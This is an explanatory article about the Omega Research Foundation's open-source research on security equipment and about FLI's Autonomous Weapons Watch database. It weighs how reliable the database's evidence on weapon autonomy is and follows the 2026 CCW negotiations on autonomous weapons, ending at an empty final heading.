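# The Omega Research Foundation and the Autonomous Weapons Watch Database

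## What is the Omega Research Foundation, and how does it work?

The Omega Research Foundation is a human rights research organisation in Manchester, England. Its seven staff investigate how companies make and sell military, security and police (MSP) equipment, and how soldiers, police officers and prison guards use it. This equipment ranges from handcuffs and tear gas to small arms and large weapon systems. Omega's *Who we are* describes its audience as campaign groups, journalists, human rights defenders and torture survivors, along with the governments, courts and UN bodies whose standards it wants to raise. In 2024 Omega partnered with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, on Autonomous Weapons Watch, a public database of weapons with autonomous features.

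Omega relies mainly on open-source research, using publicly available material such as brochures, trade-fair displays, tenders, company records, photographs and news reports. It also uses commercial sources and information from local human rights groups.

The weapons Omega studies differ in how much a person decides. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target, in this case a radar transmitter, and then flies into it. With a remote-controlled weapon, an operator decides to use force and aims and fires from a distance, as when a soldier inside an armoured vehicle fires the roof gun from a screen. A less lethal weapon is police equipment meant to subdue people with a lower risk of death than firearms,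 such as a grenade of CS, a common tear gas. These categories can overlap, since a drone that drops tear gas on a pilot's command is both remote-controlled and less lethal.

### From a photographed aerial to the European Parliament

Omega gives 1990 as the year of its founding, but its founder, Steve Wright, dates it to 1989. In *The ECHELON Trail*, Wright (2005), who had run Manchester's police monitoring unit, recalls setting up the Omega Foundation with "a trusted friend" after political support for such units in British cities had collapsed. His biography at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) also lists him as Omega's director from 1989. According to Omega Research Foundation's *Report and financial statements* (2026), the present legal body was incorporated on 7 September 2004 and registered as a charity nine days later.

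Well before that, Wright had learned the power and danger of open sources. In 1977, as a doctoral student at Lancaster University, he photographed a microwave aerial near his home for the journalist Duncan Campbell, who was working with others to map the towers that carried Britain's long-distance telephone calls. They drew one map of the official network from telephone directories and exchanges, and another from the relays they found in the field. The links that appeared only on the second map led to Menwith Hill, an American base in Yorkshire. Special Branch, the political police, searched Wright's house and university office, arrested him and took his research correspondence. He had believed such work was legal as long as he used only open sources, but the authorities held that a compilation of public facts could itself be secret.

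Omega became known for its work on the same subject twenty years later. In 1996 the European Parliament commissioned it to survey crowd-control weapons, prison and interrogation equipment, and surveillance systems, which a group of radical British scientists had called the "technology of political control". The library record for *An appraisal of technologies of political control* (Wright, 1998) describes a 110-page working document dated 6 January 1998 and lists Wright as its author, but Omega's role is not in doubt. Omega stated in a shorter version that September, *An Appraisal of the Technologies of Political Control* (Omega Foundation, 1998), that it had prepared the study and presented it to the Parliament's technology assessment panel on 18 December 1997. *EU* (Statewatch, 1998), a notice published at the time by a civil liberties group, also credits "Steve Wright of the Omega Foundation".

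Much of the study examined whether less lethal weapons deserved the name. Omega compared the kinetic energy of the plastic bullets then common in Europe with thresholds that US military scientists had used, and found that all of them fell in the range for severe injury. It also found that the CS spray British police had adopted in 1996 was five times as concentrated as comparable American products and came out five times as fast, so a person in its path received about twenty-five times as much irritant. Omega cited a police chiefs' estimate of at least 113 deaths linked to pepper spray in the United States. Among coming technologies, it listed "semi-intelligent zone-denial systems using neural networks", which might identify forbidden behaviour and punish it, an early example of the problem that Autonomous Weapons Watch now addresses.

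The press focused instead on a few pages describing ECHELON, a system through which the US National Security Agency and its partners intercepted international communications. After an article in the *Daily Telegraph*, those pages set off debates across Europe and eventually led the Parliament to set up a temporary committee. Wright acknowledges that nothing in them was new. Campbell had published on the system in 1988, and the New Zealand writer Nicky Hager had given a fuller account in a book, but the material now appeared in a formal parliamentary document. The report stated that the agency routinely intercepted all email, telephone and fax traffic in Europe, but by 2005 Wright himself wrote that ECHELON was now thought not to exist in the form first described. The report was much more successful at setting the political agenda than at describing what the system could do.

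### A small organisation with one large funder

Omega has six researchers and a part-time administrator. They make decisions collectively, and everyone earns the same rate of pay after two years' service. Omega Research Foundation's *Trustees* lists a Saudi documentary-maker and a retired water engineer on the board that oversees them. Some staff have worked in this narrow field for a very long time. Omega Research Foundation's *Neil Corney* profiles one who joined in 1996, helped develop the UN's 2020 guidance on less lethal weapons and chairs an advisory group on British police use of the Taser.

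Omega's annual income ranged from about £245,000 to £655,000 between 2021 and 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. The highest figure, for the year to March 2025, overstates the funding for that year because it includes grant money for later periods. Spending that year fell to £445,093, and at the end of it all staff were working 80 per cent of their normal hours because funds were short. European Commission grants provided £416,760, nearly two thirds of the year's income, mostly for a consortium of anti-torture groups. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust gave £162,500 and the Joffe Charitable Trust £52,000. Grants from the Oak Foundation and the Open Society Foundations ran out during the year, and the trustees warn that Omega would have to shrink drastically without another major grant.

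FLI appears neither in those accounts nor in Omega Research Foundation's *Funders*, which lists past donors as well as current ones. (The accounts leave £18,915 of "other income" without a named source, so a small payment is possible.)

Omega depends on EU funding and also sits on an expert group that advises the European Commission on its torture-trade law. The funding doesn't appear to have softened Omega's criticism, since it has proposed longer lists of banned and licensed goods, and its 2016 report on policing technologies stated that the findings were its own and carried no EU endorsement (Omega Research Foundation, 2016). The more practical risk seems to be that grants determine what Omega researches. Torture prevention has a large, steady funder, while Omega's accounts show no comparable funding for autonomous weapons.

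### Collecting the catalogues

Omega's researchers start collecting information long before anyone reports an abuse. They go to arms and security fairs, where manufacturers show their products to police forces and armies, and gather catalogues, exhibitor lists and photographs of the stands. The catalogues can be more useful than the stands. At Milipol, a security fair in Paris, for example, Amnesty International and Omega found four Chinese companies offering spiked batons, thumbcuffs and leg fetters in their marketing materials.

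Researchers add the material they bring back to an archive of paper and electronic files, which Omega has built up over more than 30 years. In *Archive*, the Omega Research Foundation estimates that it holds material from over 10,000 companies and says it believes the collection is the only one of its kind. No outsider seems to have checked either claim. The academic Anna Feigenbaum credits the archive as essential to her book *Tear Gas* (2017), and Omega lists court cases, UN investigations and the artist Banksy among its other users. Old brochures are valuable because police keep equipment in storage for years, and by the time a canister is found in a street, the company that made it may have dropped the product or changed its own name.

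Most of the archive is available only on request. Omega Research Foundation's *New arms fair and exhibitor data added to Omega’s website* (2026) reports that Omega put part of it online in July 2026 with the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group. Users can search for fairs by country, type or organiser and follow one manufacturer from event to event. Omega says some records are more complete than others and asks readers to report errors. According to Omega Research Foundation's *Scott Mason*, the researcher behind much of this work is also exploring how AI tools could help collect and analyse the data.

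Omega's visits to arms fairs sometimes produce immediate results. At Eurosatory 2024, a Paris arms fair with more than 1,000 exhibitors, its team found a South Korean company, Korea Defense Industry Corp, displaying the bomblets that a cluster munition scatters. Omega and Amnesty's French section told the organisers, who closed the stand, removed the materials and ejected the company. This kind of evidence is hard to dispute, since the bomblets were on the stand and displaying them was the offence.

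### Naming the device

When a photograph or a spent canister arrives from a protest or a prison, a researcher compares the equipment's shape, markings and construction with the archive. A match gives the product's name and maker. Researchers then trace the sale through the records listed in Omega Research Foundation's *Methodology*, including government tenders, company registries and trade data. Finally, they check whether the equipment fits the time, place and injury described by local monitors, the press and social media.

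Omega also teaches inspectors to identify equipment in places its own staff cannot enter. Under a protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, states set up national bodies that inspect prisons and police cells. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar device has to know what it is before asking why it is there. The Omega Research Foundation (2021) published a visual guide for these inspectors that sorts equipment by type, with separate entries for stun batons, stun shields and electric-shock devices worn on the body. It has also trained the UN and European torture-prevention committees and national inspectors. In September 2024 it ran online sessions for two new inspection bodies in the Brazilian states of Acre and Sergipe, together with Brazil's national body and the local group Justiça Global.

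It is harder to establish whether the training changes anything. Omega Research Foundation's *Impact* reports that prosecutors in Bahia, another Brazilian state, credited a 2021 course with helping to convict a police investigator of torture. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and the source is Omega itself.

### A grenade in Hong Kong

The best-documented example of the whole process began on the morning of 12 June 2019, when police in Hong Kong were using tear gas and rubber bullets against protesters. Someone posted a photograph of a CS grenade on Twitter, tagged to the city's Central and Western District, where the press was reporting tear gas. A journalist had also sent Omega similar pictures. Omega searched its archive and concluded that the object was "likely" an N225 Rubber Bursting CS Grenade made by the British company Chemring, a spokesman told Byline Times (*Hong Kong Protests*,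 2019). Chemring's brochures and a photograph of the same model on display at Eurosatory in 2014, both in the archive, supported the match. Omega added that it could not comment on the precise context in which police had used the grenade.

The same day, CAAT's *UK government approved the export of an unlimited quantity of crowd control* (2019) combined the identification with export records. Batchelor (2019) obtained a reply from the manufacturer, Chemring, for *Hong Kong protests*, an article in *The Independent*. Chemring confirmed that it had an export licence for Hong Kong but did not acknowledge the particular grenade. It said it had no insight into how customers used its products.

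On 25 June the Foreign Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that Britain would issue no further licences for crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong until it was satisfied on human rights. His statement is in the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Foreign Secretary calls for robust and independent investigation into the violent scenes*. Omega counts this among its successes, writing that the government suspended exports after Omega "revealed the use of UK-manufactured tear gas".

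The sentence gets the order of events right but makes both the finding and the result sound firmer than they were. It replaces "likely" with "revealed". Hunt did not mention the grenade, and Amnesty and CAAT were pressing for the same thing. No one has identified a shipment that the suspension stopped. A Foreign Office source told Hong Kong Free Press (2019) that no licences of this kind were live at the time; the last one for tear gas, for police training, dated from July 2018. CAAT had pointed to an open licence from 2015 that allowed unlimited deliveries for five years, so it should still have been valid. But a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Export Controls* (2019) gave the only remaining open licence as one from 2016 for goods such as bomb-disposal armour. Unless the 2015 licence had ended early, one of these accounts is wrong.

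A halt to new licences also could not affect grenades already in police stores. The Hong Kong force admitted that it had fired expired canisters, and Hong Kong Free Press (2019) later reported that the force had confirmed buying tear gas made in mainland China. Omega's achievement was narrower but still considerable. Within hours of a tweet, its small team in Manchester had given journalists a product name, and the British government had to answer questions about its own exports.

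### Where the evidence runs out

A catalogue is good evidence that a company offers a product, but weak evidence that the product works and no evidence that anybody bought it. Tenders and licences can identify the buyer, but a tender may end without a purchase and a licence without a delivery, and some governments publish neither. A sale through a middleman, or a secret one between two states, may leave no public trace until the equipment appears in a photograph. Even then, it is seldom clear from the photograph when the force acquired the equipment or from whom. Omega's collection is also bound to be most complete for companies that advertise.

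Confirming that a weapon was used can be just as difficult. After reports in March 2025 that someone had used a "sonic device" on people in Belgrade, Omega supplied analysis to the media and to UN experts. It still described the use as "alleged" in the annual report its trustees approved that December. Omega also has legal reasons for caution. It ranks legal action over inaccurate information among its three highest risks and tells its writers to keep their language neutral.

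The largest gap is in evidence of how weapons perform. Chemring claimed in its brochure that the N225's small CS charges "cannot be used in retaliatory mode", meaning that protesters could not throw them back. Omega's spokesman described the grenade to the press in much the same terms, and nobody quoted in the coverage had tested the claim. This matters little for a tear gas grenade, whose design is simple and whose effects are familiar, but a great deal for a drone whose maker advertises autonomous targeting. Two aircraft with identical casings can run different software, so a trade fair photograph cannot show whether a person has to approve a strike.

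## What does Autonomous Weapons Watch record, and how reliable is it?

FLI launched Autonomous Weapons Watch on 28 March 2024 as a public database for journalists, policymakers and general readers. Two of its staff announced it in the first issue of a newsletter, writing that the database would use open-source data to follow three groups of weapons: those operating in conflict areas, those that armed forces have bought and integrated into their units, and those still in experimental development. The collection covers land, air and sea, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the project's page on FLI's website. The newsletter reached its twelfth issue with Munro and Hehir's *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!* (2026).

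Use in war is the hardest of the three to document, because even wreckage or footage may not show whether a person chose the target.

Munro and Hehir described the database's contents as "the most concerning autonomous weapons" but did not explain what makes a weapon concerning or give the total number of weapons or countries. Without a stated rule for inclusion, the number of entries is hard to interpret. A country with many entries may build more of these weapons than its rivals, or its companies may advertise more.

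FLI's definitions also leave it unclear what belongs in the database. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons* (2024) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human control". On the project page, FLI narrows the term to weapons that use AI to find and kill human targets. The Harpy, which attacks radar transmitters, fits the first definition but not the second. FLI seems to apply the broader one, since it has added a missile suited to attacking air defences.

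### Who runs the database

In its announcements, FLI treats the database as its own work. Munro and Hehir called it "our new" database at the launch, and FLI wrote "We maintain a database" in the diplomats' guide that summer. It used "our" again in *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*, a newsletter with more than 43,000 subscribers. FLI does not mention Omega in any of these passages or explain who chooses the weapons, writes the entries and corrects mistakes. The database launched three days before Omega's financial year ended, but Omega's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* (2025), a notice about that year, opens with its work against torture.

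FLI probably pays for the database directly and decides what appears in it, since Omega's accounts to March 2025 name no FLI grant. Omega's share of the research is unclear. Neither the database nor Omega appears in Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024*, though the report lists only a selection of grants. According to the report, FLI spent about $17.4 million in 2024, including $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy. It raised only about $85,000 that year and drew the rest from its endowment, which comes from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

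Readers cannot assume that every entry has had the kind of archive check that Omega gave the Hong Kong grenade. FLI also campaigns for a treaty and calls these weapons "slaughterbots", so it has a reason to pick alarming examples and describe them in strong terms.

Its newsletter has contained at least one factual mistake about a weapon. In the launch issue, Munro and Hehir wrote that the Turkish company STM had exported the Bayraktar TB2 drone to Mali, but a different Turkish company, Baykar, makes that drone. The database may be more accurate than the newsletter, but Omega's archive is meant to prevent this sort of error.

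### Updates and missing trend reports

Munro and Hehir last announced new entries on 7 April 2025. They highlighted missiles that can seek and engage targets, along with a kamikaze drone the size of a football. The newsletter paused from late May 2025 until April 2026, and its editors did not mention the database when they revived it. FLI may have added weapons in the meantime without announcing them in the newsletter.

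At the launch, FLI also promised reports on trends. None appeared in the newsletter's first twelve issues, and in May 2026 FLI was still promising quarterly reports "soon" on its project page. The closest thing to a trend report was a remark in April 2025 about missiles that "appear to travel at speeds too fast for human operators" to control remotely.

The gap matters most for the three groups into which the database sorts weapons, because weapons move between them. An experimental drone can go into service within a year, and a company can abandon an advertised prototype without announcing it, so readers need to know when somebody last checked each entry.

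### The entry for Spear 3

FLI's example of a missile too fast to control was Spear 3, a small cruise missile that the European company MBDA is developing for the Royal Air Force. The entry pairs it with MBDA's Orchestrike software, and the newsletter illustrated it with a picture from MBDA.

The maker and the basic design are not in doubt. AIN (2024), an aviation news outlet, reported that an F-35 fighter can carry up to eight Spears in its internal weapon bays and that the missile can hit moving targets at long range in all weather. Orchestrike lets missiles exchange information with each other and the launch aircraft. If the enemy intercepts one missile on its way to a priority target, the others can reassign that target among themselves.

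Orchestrike also fits fairly clearly into the database's third group, weapons in development. MBDA paid for much of the work itself, and a British defence laboratory contributed £3.5 million through a project that began in 2021, according to Aviation Week's *Spear 3 Missile Will Be MBDA's First Collaborative Orchestrike Weapon*. MBDA unveiled the software at the Paris Air Show in 2023. A year later, it described Orchestrike as moving "from concept towards capability" in a press release reprinted as ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024).

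It is much harder to establish who chooses the target. In the release, MBDA promises that the missiles will only operate "within the boundaries of operator input". AIN printed nearly the same sentence without attributing it to the company, so a researcher who cited both would appear to have two sources but would have only one. Airforce Technology's *Orchestrike AI unveiled for the first time on SPEAR cruise missile* likewise states that a human operator "remains in the loop". It also quotes Greg Nunn, an MBDA sales spokesman, who suggested that the missiles could change targets as late as about 20 seconds before impact.

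MBDA's phrase "operator input" could mean two things. A pilot might choose each vehicle to destroy and leave the software to divide the list among the missiles. Or the pilot might mark an area and a type of vehicle, and the missiles would find the vehicles themselves. Spear 3 would be an autonomous weapon system only in the second case.

*Spear 3*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the second reading for some missions. It describes two seekers, the sensors that guide the missile in the last part of its flight. One makes detailed radar images, which recognition algorithms evaluate "without human intervention", so the missile can find its own target. The other follows a laser beam that a person points at the target. Because the radar seeker recognizes targets itself, the missile would raise questions about autonomy even without Orchestrike.

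FLI's argument about speed is weaker. Aviation Week reports that the aircraft can already redirect a Spear 3 in flight through its data link, so the missile's speed alone does not put it beyond human control. FLI could have made a better argument with Nunn's figure, because a pilot who learned of a new target 20 seconds before impact would have very little time to check it, even with a perfect connection.

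The entry identifies a real weapon and a real reason for concern, but it can't establish that the missile will attack without human control, because the evidence consists of descriptions of a design, mostly from the manufacturer.

### Why autonomy is hard to see from outside

Spear 3 is typical in having more than one mode. In November 2024, Munro and Hehir described the Bullfrog, an American gun system for shooting down drones, which keeps a person in control but can reportedly also operate without one. The gun would look the same from outside either way. Armies can also change how much control a person has later, by altering the software or their own rules for using the weapon.

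In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament, the political scientist Tom Watts wrote of weapons with "latent autonomous functions", meaning abilities that a weapon has whether or not its users switch them on. A brochure may show that a weapon has such a function, but only the user can confirm whether it was on. Watts urged the government to release more information about how people and machines work together in operating these weapons.

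Manufacturers have reasons both to overstate and to understate how autonomous their weapons are. Autonomy appeals to armies that expect an enemy to jam their radio links, and the French company Thales claimed an "unparalleled level of autonomous operation" for its drone swarms. But when journalists or lawyers ask about the same feature, a company may prefer to stress the human operator. An admission against the company's interest is therefore better evidence than a boast, but such admissions are rare.

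### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition that STM makes in Turkey. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya between the Government of National Accord and forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* quotes the central passage, in which the panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons" systems. The panel gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the latter.

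The panel added that the autonomous systems' programming let them attack without a data connection to their operator. Many news organisations took this as the first report of a drone attacking people on its own. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, more carefully calls it a report of "a possible use".

The panel's wording supports that caution. The word "or" leaves open whether drones under human control carried out the attacks. "Remotely engaged" would be an odd description of an attack with no human operator. The statement about programming describes what the weapons could do, without establishing that any of them did it in a particular attack.

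STM denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously, but that does not settle the question. A product profile by Airforce Technology says that a single soldier can operate the drone "in autonomous as well as manual modes", that it can track and hit targets beyond the soldier's line of sight, and that its mission can be aborted in flight. The profile and the denial could both be true if "autonomous" means only that the Kargu-2 can steer itself to a target a soldier has chosen, or if the drone can choose targets itself but no one in Libya used it that way.

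*Western media targets STM's Kargu-2*, an article in the Turkish trade publication TurDef, complained of a campaign against the drone. It pointed out that the Red Cross had named both the Kargu-2 and Israel's Harop, another loitering munition, but that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had then mentioned only the Turkish weapon. The complaint about the coverage is fair, but it is not evidence of what happened in Libya. To establish that, investigators would need data from a recovered drone or testimony from the people who launched it.

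FLI has described the case with varying care. In the launch issue, Munro and Hehir wrote that the UN had said STM's systems "hunted down and remotely engaged" soldiers, which leaves out the panel's "or". On its project page, FLI states as fact that armies have used autonomous weapons on the battlefield. In its guide for diplomats, which is closer to the evidence, FLI acknowledges reports of such use but adds that "independently verified accounts are limited".

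### What observers can infer

FLI was more explicit about these limits by April 2026. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, Munro and Hehir wrote that outsiders "cannot fully know" how far a military is using AI unless that military confirms it. A manufacturer's confirmation would not be enough, because only the military knows what level of autonomy it used. Munro and Hehir also listed several clues that observers can look for.

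The first is the scale of an attack. The United States and Israel claimed 4,000 strikes in four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. That pace suggests software is helping staff find and rank targets. But staff can pass those targets to human pilots in ordinary aircraft, so a large number of strikes is weak evidence that the weapons themselves are autonomous.

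Swarms are another clue, since one person can't steer dozens of drones at once. A swarm suggests that the drones are navigating by themselves, though somebody may still have chosen their destinations before take-off.

Munro and Hehir also consider autonomous navigation and attack highly probable when a weapon has no stable data link or GPS signal. This is better evidence, but there are other explanations. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, so their pilots need no radio link, and a cruise missile can reach fixed coordinates using internal navigation. The evidence is strongest when a weapon without any connection hits a target that has moved since launch. Even then, the operator may have locked the weapon onto that target before losing contact.

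Official confirmation can take years. In the same issue, Munro and Hehir pointed to an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and *The Independent* into a 2024 strike in Iraq. They said it produced the first government confirmation that an AI-enabled attack had killed a civilian. The case concerned AI assistance with a strike, not a weapon choosing its own target, which would be even harder to prove.

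### How it compares with other datasets

FLI had paid for a similar project almost a decade earlier. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* records that Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, won a grant in 2015 from a research programme that Elon Musk had funded with $10 million. Roff worked with Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, to study how much control people need to keep over weapons. The project was meant to produce an open-access database of "semi-autonomous" weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2023), and Roff's dataset followed in 2016. "Semi-autonomous" suited the evidence better than "autonomous" because it allowed for weapons in which people and software share the work.

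The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) produced another early dataset. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) examines separate functions, including movement, targeting, intelligence-gathering and cooperation with other machines, which avoids having to label a whole weapon autonomous or not. It covers air defences, systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, robotic sentries, guided munitions and loitering weapons. Spear 3, for example, would count as a guided munition with autonomy in targeting and, through Orchestrike, in cooperation. Both datasets are now mainly of historical value because they predate the drone war in Ukraine.

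A more recent catalogue by Bode and Tom Watts (2023) covers fewer weapons in greater depth. It records the technical details, development history and use of automation for a global sample of 24 loitering munitions. It also lists the kinds of sources used: manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' publications, news reports, earlier catalogues and open-source intelligence projects. A companion study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), considers what these technologies mean for human control. For questions about loitering munitions, the catalogue is a better starting point than FLI's database because its scope is clear, though it can't cover weapons that appeared later.

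Autonomous Weapons Watch draws on earlier catalogues, which creates a risk common to all such projects. If one database repeats a manufacturer's claim and a second cites the first, the claim appears to have independent support. A careful user therefore has to trace each entry to its original source, often a manufacturer's brochure.

The nearest current equivalent to Autonomous Weapons Watch is the weapons monitoring by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It too belongs to an organisation that wants a treaty, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) offers a helpful way to compare weapons, by whether a person sets the specific place and time of an attack or leaves the weapon to respond to what its sensors detect. Many older weapons of the second kind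 were defensive, stayed in one place near their operators and could attack only a few types of target. Newer ones can cover a larger area for longer and may recognise more complex targets.

Outsiders can check some of this information. An engineer can estimate a drone's range and flight time from its size, engine and battery, and footage may confirm the estimate. These figures show how far and for how long a weapon could operate after a person launches it, but not who chooses the target.

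## How does the database bear on the debate over rules for autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. FLI wants a treaty and offers Autonomous Weapons Watch as part of the evidence for one. How much that evidence matters depends on what the governments disagree about.

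### What states disagree about

One dispute is over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A narrow definition covers only machines that operate with no human control, while a broad one also includes missiles that recognise a target by themselves after a pilot launches them. Under the narrow definition, a government can support a ban and still keep nearly every weapon its army wants. China may be an example. In its 2024 guide for diplomats, the Future of Life Institute counted China as a supporter of a treaty, but China had backed only a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons "if and when conditions are ripe".

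Governments also disagree about whether existing law is enough, though they accept that international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars are fought, applies to these weapons. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for adding to those rules, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria replied, in effect, that general rules leave too much to each government, and warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

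Even supporters of a treaty disagree about where to negotiate it. South Africa asked for negotiations but cautioned against moving them out of the CCW, where the main military powers take part. FLI, which is more sceptical of the CCW, pointed out in 2024 that 66 UN members did not belong to the convention, and that talks there largely left out human rights violations and the spread of weapons to armed groups. It thought a treaty was most likely to emerge from the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto.

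### The two-tier approach and the Red Cross proposals

Many supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. FLI's version would ban weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. It would limit where all others could operate and for how long.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, has made the most influential proposal of this type. Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots are here*, a campaign page, summarises its three recommendations:

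- a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people;
- a ban on those that behave in highly unpredictable ways;
- regulation of the others, with a requirement for human control.

The ICRC does not want to ban all military AI, and automated missile defences do not raise the same concerns for it.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives its reasoning on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, at serious risk. It also warns that these weapons, if developed, could be used in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

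The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only those objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but unlike a tank, it may be back in ordinary service by the time the weapon reaches it. The restriction therefore reduces the harm when a weapon triggers an attack some time after its operator has lost sight of the target.

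### The arguments for and against a treaty

Supporters argue that rules work best if they are adopted early. In a separate paper, the ICRC (2026) cites the CCW's Protocol IV, which banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. The precedent shows that the CCW can act in advance, but the comparison is imperfect because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a missile, a boat or a gun, rather than a recognisable device with one purpose. There is also less time. When the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president renewed their call for a treaty in August 2026, they said a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", as quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

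New Zealand argued at the September meeting that a binding treaty would set common obligations and strengthen compliance with existing law, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria, Brazil and Mexico said that the CCW had discussed the subject for long enough and that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate would achieve little.

The states on the other side gave different reasons. Russia said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war, and that human control was important but each state should decide how to exercise it. India warned against stigmatising new technology and noted that countries face different threats. The United States, which did not reject an instrument outright, asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, because governments had yet to agree on how the existing rules apply in detail or when a modified weapon needs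 a fresh legal review. It also wanted states to share information voluntarily about their own practice.

Russia's point about reducing harm is compatible with a two-tier treaty, since the regulated tier would still permit an accurate weapon that finds and attacks tanks. The conflict is over who sets the standard of control. If each state sets its own standard, no government can say that another has fallen short.

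Singapore's objection is harder to answer. It told the meeting that many would see a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but that a premature one, without the states most able to build these weapons, would hardly be effective. FLI replies to this argument by pointing to the 1997 landmine treaty, which it says led the United States, Russia and China to limit their use and production of mines even though they never ratified it. This only partly answers the objection, because a government can reverse a voluntary policy whenever it feels threatened. FLI's stronger argument is that a treaty could slow the spread of cheap autonomous weapons among smaller states and armed groups even if the great powers did not join.

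Some governments prefer commitments without legal force. Parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, and in 2023 the United States introduced a political declaration that military AI should be ethical and responsible. FLI criticises the declaration for prohibiting nothing, but that also makes such texts easier to agree on. Switzerland has suggested combining binding and political commitments as a compromise, though it still wants a binding instrument.

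### From a common text to a weaker mandate

By September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had met for 30 days over three years to draft the "elements of an instrument". Its mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding, so governments with opposite aims could work on one text. They adopted the text by consensus on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the text included an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, steps to reduce risks at different stages of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

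The agreement required concessions. In August the ICRC had urged governments to keep the ban on weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires, and to keep the requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. Brazil said afterwards that the final text included neither the ban nor the requirements, and Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The draft had already lost the rule restricting targets to military objectives by nature, and it never included the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wanted.

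Delegations disagreed on whether the result followed the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it did, while Cuba listed that approach among the things the text had failed to reflect. The two views may be compatible, because the text can have separate sections for prohibitions and regulations and still prohibit very little beyond what the law already forbids. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a similar split outside the negotiations, with the Dutch foreign minister welcoming an important step and campaigners accusing leading countries of delay.

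On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted its fourth annual resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states supported it. The first, in November 2023, received 164 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions, so support has stayed high without growing. States can vote for these resolutions without supporting a treaty. The United States did not vote against the 2023 resolution, although FLI listed it the following year among the states opposed to new law.

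When the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), published that morning, forecast the outcome fairly accurately. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a large majority in favour of such an instrument.

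*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and he relies on delegates' reports for some of what happened behind closed doors. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday night its supporters first accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" and then, at about two in the morning, one whose legal force the text did not settle. Russia reportedly still objected to two expressions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

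The second deletion may matter more. Diplomats can elaborate a text much as they negotiate one, but without "prohibitions and restrictions" the mandate no longer commits them to the two-tier approach. ABC News quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the result a "significant achievement" but conceding that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. There may also be a route inside the convention. Panama had suggested in September that governments explore its Article 8, which sets out how parties can propose additional protocols.

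### What a list of weapons adds

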